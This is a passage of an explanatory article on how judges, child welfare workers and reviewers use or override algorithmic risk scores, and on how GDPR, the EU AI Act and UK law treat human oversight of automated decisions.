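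In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." The checklist stayed the same, and the law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use them as a comparison group:

effect = (change for low- and moderate-risk defendants) − (change for high-risk defendants)

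The subtraction removes the effect of anything else that changed for both groups at the same time. By this measure, the recommendation raised the share of white defendants released without a money requirement by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants by 9.4. As in the invented example, both gained, but white defendants gained much more. Before the law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally.

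Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. Their higher average scores explain part of this gap, but it would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed the recommendation exactly.

Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by about 75%, and what remained could have been due to chance. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, and judges in such counties responded most to the law. For every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload, the response was about 4 points weaker. Even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike, Black defendants statewide would have gained less, because they more often came before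 judges who made little use of the recommendation.

Some of the gap may also have arisen within individual judges' caseloads. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier analysis of 383,080 decisions about men, found that differences between judges explained most of the change for low-risk defendants but not for moderate-risk ones. The link with the makeup of a judge's caseload is also uncertain, since it lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. The abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions the racial result. That version also accounts for the law's requirement that judges consider risk levels, which some had probably ignored before. It estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff, down from 50% in the earlier version.

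### Virginia's judges had other aims

Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in felony sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In a 2019 version, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, according to a summary of the research from HDSI (2021), Harvard's data science initiative.

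Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they were pursuing aims the tool did not measure. The clearest example is that judges tended to be lenient with young people, who receive high scores because they reoffend more often. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because he is less to blame. Researchers who count only reoffending will record this as a mistake, though the judge chose deliberately and the law allows it.

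Young defendants therefore benefited from the judges' discretion. Race also affected how judges applied the scores. Albright cites the Virginia study as evidence that judges may be more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score.

### Inferring what a detained person would have done

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate than sentences because the law gives judges a narrower aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analyzed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues call either event misconduct.

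The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

To find out whether these overrides improved decisions, the researchers had to estimate how the people released would have behaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Here is roughly how their method works, with invented numbers.

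1. **Hold the release rate fixed.** Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released commit misconduct. The fair comparison is with an algorithm that also releases 80%, choosing those with the lowest scores. Otherwise a judge could look more accurate just by releasing fewer people.
2. **Find the missing outcomes.** Judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody observed what those people would have done.
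3. **Compare judges with similar caseloads.** The court's shift system assigns cases almost at random among judges who work at similar times. Suppose one judge released 80% of the low-score defendants and 12% of those released committed misconduct, while another released 90% and the figure was 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. This is the estimate for all low-score defendants, including those whom judges detained.
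4. **Subtract.** The judge's 17% minus the algorithm's 14% gives 3 percentage points of additional misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to the results of all 62 judges and repeated the calculation for a range of score cutoffs. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

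The 90% is a share of judges, not of individual overrides. A judge in that group may have made many good overrides, but the bad ones outweighed them. Allowing for sampling error, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was probably between 78% and 100%. The share who did worse than chance is less certain and could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

The comparison with chance depends on a surprising estimate. Among the 83% of defendants who got out before trial, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both to be true, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about

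(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

That would mean judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the 14.7% figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from near zero to 20%.

Without the comparison between judges, the share doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all behaved badly. The main result does not depend much on extending the lines, however. In a more cautious calculation, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

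Judges might also have cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

### The judges who improved on the algorithm

About 10% of judges were more accurate than the algorithm. To measure fairness, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have had, and the more accurate judges were more likely to be among them. Judges in this city did not have to give up accuracy to treat the races more equally.

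The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

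Some judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, a judge might become stricter with unrelated defendants. Release rates among the less accurate judges fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The more accurate judges showed no such drop.

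A court could not easily pick out the better judges in advance, because years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, though estimates for individual judges are imprecise. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so a court that kept records for long enough might give some judges more discretion than others.

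### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. It uses county records to predict whether each child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report, and it shows the highest risk as a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

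For a time, a fault made the tool read some record entries as zero and give some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on the screen. The two were usually the same or close. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, some from before the county introduced the tool.

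Workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different kinds of reports. Among those with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good, because after investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others. Workers also investigated 66% of all the reports that needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those that the tool had put in that category by mistake.

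The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these families about as often as families whose scores were correct. They therefore did more to protect children whose risk the tool had underestimated than to help families whose risk it had overestimated.

The experiment does not show that workers noticed the fault. A worker who listened to the call, read the records and gave the score only some weight would investigate more of the troubling cases whatever score the tool displayed. Workers could also open the records that the tool had misread, so they were well placed to make up for missing data. That is easier than recognizing when a working model has made a wrong prediction. In laboratory studies of risk scores, people who saw only the facts the model used were bad at recognizing its wrong predictions.

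### Whether workers narrowed the racial gap

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including identification numbers that several children could share, and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to rerun every calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children the workers sent for investigation and the share the tool alone would have sent.

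| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The difference between the tool and the workers barely changed with the new data. But the last row suggests a more modest conclusion than the original paper's title. The racial gap in workers' decisions was 7.8 points before the tool arrived and 7.1 points afterward, so workers hardly narrowed it. They kept it from growing to the size it would have reached if the tool had made the decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool's arrival did little to change racial disparities.

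Those figures are simulated, because the county never let the tool decide alone. They match the share of children whom the tool labeled high risk, which implies a rule of investigating all of those children and no others. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 58% of all children, more than the workers did. A gap in percentage points can shrink simply because there are fewer investigations, but ratios avoid most of this problem. Using the tool alone, the county would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times as often when workers made decisions with the tool, so the workers' decisions were less unequal in ratio as well as in percentage points.

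The new data did not support the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers. The tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5% in the original data, compared with 48.4% and 50.4% in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because an investigation can affect whether a child is later placed in foster care, and because workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

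A smaller racial gap is not necessarily fairer. If Black children in the reports really faced greater danger, investigating the two groups more equally could leave some of those children unprotected. But the records may exaggerate the danger. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reviews research arguing that agencies watch some families too closely and that tools such as Allegheny's build this into their predictions. A family that agencies have watched for years has more entries in its records, which alone can raise its score. The racial gap alone can't show whether a worker who overrides a high score is sparing such a family a needless and frightening investigation or overlooking a child who needs help.

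An algorithm can also reduce disparities in workers' own decisions. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of judging the child by a stereotype. The workers told the researchers that they wanted greater equality, so the result may not apply to agencies whose staff have other priorities.

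### Why the workers seem to do better than the judges

The findings differ partly because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers were less likely to follow a faulty score than a correct one. Judges might also pass this easier test, and nobody has shown that the workers would do as well as a properly working algorithm. The accuracy figures from Allegheny are too sensitive to changes in the data to settle that question.

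There are also reasons to expect a real difference. Hotline workers hear the call, which the tool doesn't use, and can look through hundreds of items in the county's records. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges and a court officer's concerns, but on balance this extra information made most judges' decisions worse.

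Training may matter as well. The Allegheny workers had learned to make decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. The tool showed its score without explaining it. An explanation might have helped workers discover the fault, or persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records. Experience alone is probably not enough, since more experienced bail judges were no better at overriding the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the additional facts are worth considering.

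Judges and workers also face different consequences for their mistakes. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the judge made a mistake. When a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides*, an article about the Kentucky research. A simplified version of Albright's theory shows how this can affect decisions. Suppose that detaining someone costs a judge D in criticism and expense, and that releasing someone who then commits misconduct costs M. If p is the probability of misconduct, the judge does better to detain when

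p × M > D, or p > D ÷ M

If M is five times D, the judge will detain anyone with a risk above 20%. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. If that halves M, the threshold rises to 40%. In a county where the public is less forgiving, M might fall only to four times D, and the threshold would rise to 25%. A defendant with a 30% risk would then go home in the first county and stay in jail in the second, although both judges had the same recommendation and agreed about the risk. This could explain Kentucky's racial gap if judges with more Black defendants expected less protection from blame. Avoiding blame is a different motive from wanting to look skilled, which can also lead people to override an algorithm.

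Child welfare workers face a similar imbalance, because a child's death after a dismissed report attracts far more attention than an unnecessary investigation. That may be why the Allegheny workers were better at catching scores that were too low. The county's rules also favor investigation, since a worker needs approval to dismiss a high-scoring report but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Unlike bail judges, however, the workers can't respond to blame by being stricter with everyone. The agency seems to investigate as many reports as its resources allow, so each additional investigation leaves less time for another family.

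## Whether people judged by an algorithm find it fairer when a human can change the result

Letting a bail judge override a risk score gives the judge some control over the result, but not the defendant. The defendant may still find the decision fairer because a judge could have changed it, or may care only about being released. The 2018 experiments don't answer this question, because their participants were the people using a model to forecast students' math scores. Nobody asked the students, who had nothing at stake in the forecasts.

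Operators and the people they judge want different things from the power to change an algorithm's result. A forecaster who earns a bonus for accuracy wants to be accurate, while a loan applicant wants the loan and, if refused, may want a chance to make their case.

### Where process control and outcome control come from

The terms "process control" and "outcome control" come from research on how people settle disputes. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people find a decision fairer when they have more control over the process and the outcome. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies this theory to algorithms. Process control originally meant influence over what evidence a decision-maker considers, how it is presented and which rules apply to it. Outcome control, which Houlden and colleagues called "decision control" in 1978, meant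 the power to appeal or change the decision afterward. Both kinds of control belonged to the person affected by the decision, whereas research on algorithm aversion uses the terms for control held by the algorithm's operator.

Having a say can make an unfavorable result more acceptable because presenting evidence or appealing improves the chance that a mistake is corrected. It may also show people that the decision-maker respects them, which could matter even if the result stays the same. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which people judged a decision fairer if they could voice an opinion, even when it was too late to affect the result. It also cites a 1996 review that found procedure matters most to people who get a bad result.

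If respect explains much of the effect, an organization could make its decisions seem fairer without correcting any of them.

### Changing an algorithm's division of goods

Lee and colleagues gave the people affected control over the outcome. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 participants divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each and kept their shares. Everyone assigned points to the items they wanted. For each possible division, the website Spliddit totaled the points each person had given to the items they would receive, then chose the division where the product of these totals was largest. Suppose one division gives Ann items worth 700 points to her and Ben items worth 500 to him, while another gives each of them items worth 550. The products are 350,000 and 302,500, so the algorithm picks the first division, although some people would call the second fairer.

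Participants rated the result's fairness from 1 to 7 three times. They gave the first rating after seeing only the division, and the second after seeing how the algorithm worked and how many points everyone had given each item. They gave the third after trying out changes on their own, discussing them and having the chance to agree on a new division. The table combines the averages that Lee and colleagues report separately for people who at first thought the result fair and people who did not.

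| When participants gave the rating | Fairness of their own share | Fairness of the group's result |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the division | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

Fairness ratings rose by almost a point after the chance to make changes, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. In interviews, 17 participants said that trying alternatives had shown them the algorithm's division might be the best available, so some of the rise was well founded even where the division stayed the same.

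The discussion may also have mattered more than the power to change the result. One participant thought another should have an item after learning that she wanted it for a flight. No group discussed the division without being able to change it, and no comparison group simply rated the same division three times, so the experiment can't separate the effects of control, discussion and repeated rating. Control also had limits in practice. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, but the group kept the original division after a third person pointed out how many points the giver would lose.

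These participants operated the system as well as receiving its results, and they bargained with equals over a few dollars' worth of food. People who apply to a bank are in a weaker position.

### A human overseer or a right to contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional person whose loan application a bank had rejected. Some participants read that an algorithm made the decisions alone, and others read that a bank employee checked them when the algorithm's confidence was low. Some also read an explanation of the rejection. About a third read that Kim could not contest it. The others read that Kim could either object and send more information to the same system, or ask a new human reviewer to make a new decision.

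Participants answered seven questions about the fairness of the procedure, on a scale from −3 to 3. The right to contest raised the average (p < .001), and its two forms had about the same effect. The employee's oversight made no detectable difference (p = .95), and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. Explanations raised participants' ratings of the information Kim received.

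Oversight may have failed to make the decision seem fairer because it gave the bank's employee control over the outcome and gave Kim, the applicant, none. The right to contest gave Kim some of that control. Participants also had little reason to think the employee had looked at Kim's application, since the employee checked only uncertain cases.

Even the right to contest a decision improved some ratings much more than others. By far the largest effect was on whether the decision could be corrected, but participants had just read that it could be. The average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 to −0.81 when Kim could object to the same system, and to −0.65 when the objection went to a new reviewer. The average for whether Kim had influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 with the same system and −1.30 with a new reviewer. On average, participants still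 thought Kim had neither a voice nor influence.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found more support for human involvement. They asked people to rate procedures for making decisions about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, without telling them the outcome of any decision. People rated a procedure fairest when an algorithm advised a human who kept a high degree of control, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They seem to have preferred human control because they thought it made decisions more accurate. The forecasting experiments give little support for that belief when the human has no information that the algorithm lacks.

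In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the human decision-maker's profile also affected how fair people thought a decision was, because it changed their view of that person's ability and integrity.

### Whether applicants want an appeal only to correct mistakes

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value having a say for its own sake. They asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems that might evaluate them. Six features of the systems varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

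| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. This differs from the result with Kim's loan, probably because the human here made the decision instead of checking a few of the algorithm's decisions.

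Applicants valued the appeal nearly equally at every error rate, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should want it more when a system makes more mistakes. For example, if appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would overturn the rejections of 15 out of 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 30, but only 5 when it wrongly rejects 10.

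The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the appeal's value came from correcting mistakes. Applicants valued each percentage point off the error rate at about 1.4 points (28.5 ÷ 20). If they expected appeals to reverse a share r of wrongful rejections, and the system wrongly rejected e percent of qualified applicants, correction would be worth

1.425 × r × e

Between error rates of 10% and 30%, this value would rise by 28.5 × r, so a rise of at most 3 points means r is at most about .105. At an error rate of 20%, correction would account for no more than 3 of the 15.6 points. On this estimate, most of the appeal's value came from something else, such as respect or a dislike of unaccountable systems.

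The estimate assumes that people expected appeals to work equally well at every error rate. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may lose faith in a company's appeals as it makes more errors, in which case the estimate would understate the value of correction. The choices were also hypothetical, and appeals required no time or effort from applicants.

### Human review beforehand or on appeal

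*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a human review an algorithm's decisions only when someone appeals, instead of checking them all beforehand. Reviewers would have fewer cases, and the person appealing could supply facts that the algorithm lacks. For instance, an algorithm that allocates kidneys may reasonably consider how far an organ must travel, but a reviewer could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where the distance is always unusually long.

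An appeal also has an advantage for the applicant, because nobody appeals against getting a loan. Suppose an algorithm approves a share a of applicants. A human would reverse a share s of its approvals and a share r of its rejections. If every rejected applicant appeals, the chance of getting the loan is

- with review beforehand: a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r
- with review on appeal: a + (1 − a)r

Suppose an algorithm approves 60% of loan applications, and a human reviewer would reverse 10% of the approvals and 20% of the rejections. An applicant's chance of getting a loan is 62% if the reviewer checks every decision before it is issued, and 68% if the reviewer checks only rejections, after applicants appeal. Some of the additional loans may go to people who can't repay them, so the bank might prefer to have decisions reviewed before they are issued.

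Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, asked 295 people to imagine applying for a loan and choose between having a human involved before the decision and being able to appeal afterward. People preferred to have a human involved beforehand, apparently because they disliked having an algorithm decide first. In a second experiment with 974 people, the researchers told some participants that a human's revision could also hurt them, especially if the first decision was in their favor. They report that this warning could lead people to prefer appeals. The warning's effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm made the first decision (p < .001), but this interaction explained only about 2% of the variation in preferences.

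Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that people should not have a right of appeal to a human, because adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who reviewed either every case or cases that researchers had picked. Reviewers could do better on appeals, where someone believes the algorithm is wrong and may have evidence to prove it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing the two arrangements.

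Like judges' overrides, appeals can create a disparity that the algorithm didn't have. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 reliable borrowers in each of two neighborhoods. In the first, 60 appeal, and in the second, where people have less time and less help with paperwork, 20 do. If half the appeals succeed, 70 borrowers remain wrongly refused in the first neighborhood and 90 in the second. Yet everyone who appealed may feel the bank treated them fairly. Cohen and colleagues suggest providing free assistants to help people appeal, as public defenders help people accused of crimes.

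They also suggest reviewing similar appeals together to expose bias. For example, one hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. It recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for white patients with the same needs, because less had been spent on Black patients' care. A reviewer might notice this pattern across many appeals but miss it in a single one.

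### Whether decisions can seem fairer without being fairer

People judge the same errors differently depending on whether they think a person or an algorithm made them. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people on Mechanical Turk predictions about whether ten loan applicants, five men and five women, would repay. Some participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and others that a "statistical model" had. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had repaid.

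Eight applicants had repaid, and the predictions were wrong about four of them. In the unbiased version, these were two men and two women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the lender would have refused every woman who had repaid and none of the men who had.

Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation (p < .05), although the predictions were identical. The two had similar ratings until the first mistake. That mistake lowered the model's fairness rating by more than the analyst's in the biased version (p < .05), but the difference was not significant in the unbiased version. With only about 45 people in each of the four groups, it is uncertain whether bias widened the gap. Still, people rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model, and two who had seen the biased analyst praised the analyst's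 fairness.

Mok and colleagues compared a human with a model, not a model alone with a model under human oversight. But their result suggests a risk that a bank's customers will object less to a biased decision if they believe an employee made it than if they know it came from an algorithm.

Human involvement can make a procedure seem fairer while doing little to change its decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people to rate a procedure in which the human usually just followed the algorithm. People rated it as fair as one run entirely by humans, and fairer than one run by the algorithm alone, although most of its decisions would have been the algorithm's.

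The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment also valued human involvement when the human could not correct the AI's wrongful rejections. In one arrangement, AI made suggestions and a human decided about everyone. In another, AI screened applicants first and the human chose only among those who passed, so the human never considered anyone the AI had wrongly rejected. The first arrangement made job seekers 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and the second made them 25.7 points more likely. Their preference for the first did not grow when the AI made more wrongful rejections, although it should have if they wanted the human to catch them.

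Some people may not have noticed the difference, since they were comparing six features at once. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) argues that people often judge fairness with simple rules of thumb, especially when they lack the time or motivation to think further. One such rule could be that a process is fairer if a human makes the decision. This rule would work well enough where humans examine each case carefully, but it would also lead people to judge a company as fairer for employing a human who approved whatever the algorithm recommended.

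People can also fail to notice real differences in fairness. Mok and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favor, even when it was obviously biased against other groups. Participants in Mok and colleagues' own study saw ten cases and learned the truth about each, whereas a rejected applicant normally sees one decision and never learns whether similar applicants were wrongly refused. Surveys of applicants can show whether they feel respected, but not whether a bank's reviewers reduce a disparity.

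## What the evidence implies for laws that require human oversight

European law may require a bank to have human reviewers, whether or not they make its lending fairer. The European Union's data protection law restricts important decisions made without human involvement, and its newer AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and overrule certain systems. British data protection law, which Parliament revised in 2025, imposes extra duties when decisions are made without "meaningful" human involvement.

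### What the laws require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the EU since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this kind of rule back to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess someone's behavior.

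An organization can still make such a decision without a human if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Whether Article 22 applies often depends on the word "solely." Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 that a reviewer who approves every score doesn't count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after a German credit agency that produced scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Verfassungsblog (2023),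 the court relied on the German judges' description of lending, in which a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people who never invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

A refusal rate alone can't show how much a lender relies on a score. A loan officer who refuses 98% of low scorers may have read each file and agreed with the score, or may have looked only at the score. Experimenters distinguish these possibilities by asking people for their own judgment before showing them the advice. A regulator could ask a bank to have its loan officers judge a sample of applications before seeing the scores.

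In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million because its software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The authority's deputy chair said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such consequences, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Because the authority found the decisions fully automated, the case gives other companies little guidance on how much a human reviewer must do.

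The AI Act sets a different kind of duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that organizations use for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, the builder of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
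- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes it, Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is August 2, 2028. When the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, the EU's institutions were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

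*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the two EU laws require different things. Article 22 seems to require a human to take part in each decision, while Article 14 requires effective oversight, which someone can provide by monitoring the system and intervening when needed. A human can therefore take part in every decision without overseeing the system effectively.

### The British test

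Since February 5, 2026, British organizations have had more freedom to make significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

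The data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on this test in March 2026. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should look at the decision while they can still affect it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the facts behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organization should also record what the reviewer did. The consultation closed in May, and in November the ICO still described its guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

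The draft does not count people who only design a system or enter its data. This largely excludes process control, even though process control can be a good way to use what staff know, as when merchants changed an inventory algorithm's sales forecasts. If a lender gave its staff only process control, its decisions would probably still count as solely automated, even if the staff's knowledge improved them.

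Applicants have the rights to respond, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision only when the decision is solely automated. A bank that adds a genuine reviewer therefore no longer has to offer those rights under these rules. The experiment about Kim's rejected loan suggests that applicants could lose a protection people value and get a reviewer they hardly notice.

### What oversight is for

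People defend human oversight on several grounds, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

| Purpose | What would count as success | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Staff use a good model, and the people it judges accept the result | Even a small power to adjust raised uptake by 21 points. The people judged care more about who decides and whether they can appeal |
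| Accuracy | Final decisions are better than the algorithm's own | Rare when reviewers have no extra information, and uncertain when they do |
| Fairness | The gap between groups is smaller than in the algorithm's own answers | Laypeople widened it for defendants. Child welfare workers kept it smaller than their tool would have |
| Accountability | Someone with power over the decision answers for it | The experiments hardly measure this |
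| Dignity | The organization treats the person as an individual | Job seekers valued an appeal even when it would correct few mistakes |

Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For that purpose, accuracy and fairness matter most, and higher uptake helps only if it leads to better decisions. Supporters of the law also consider acceptance. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved, and connects this with the Act's aim of building public confidence. If the human corrects few of the system's mistakes, some of that confidence will be misplaced.

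Dignity comes closest to the original idea behind Article 22. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the rule as protecting a person from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. An experiment on accuracy can't refute that principle, but it can show whether the human decision-maker really considered the case or merely approved a score, which wouldn't satisfy the principle.

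### Green's case against oversight policies

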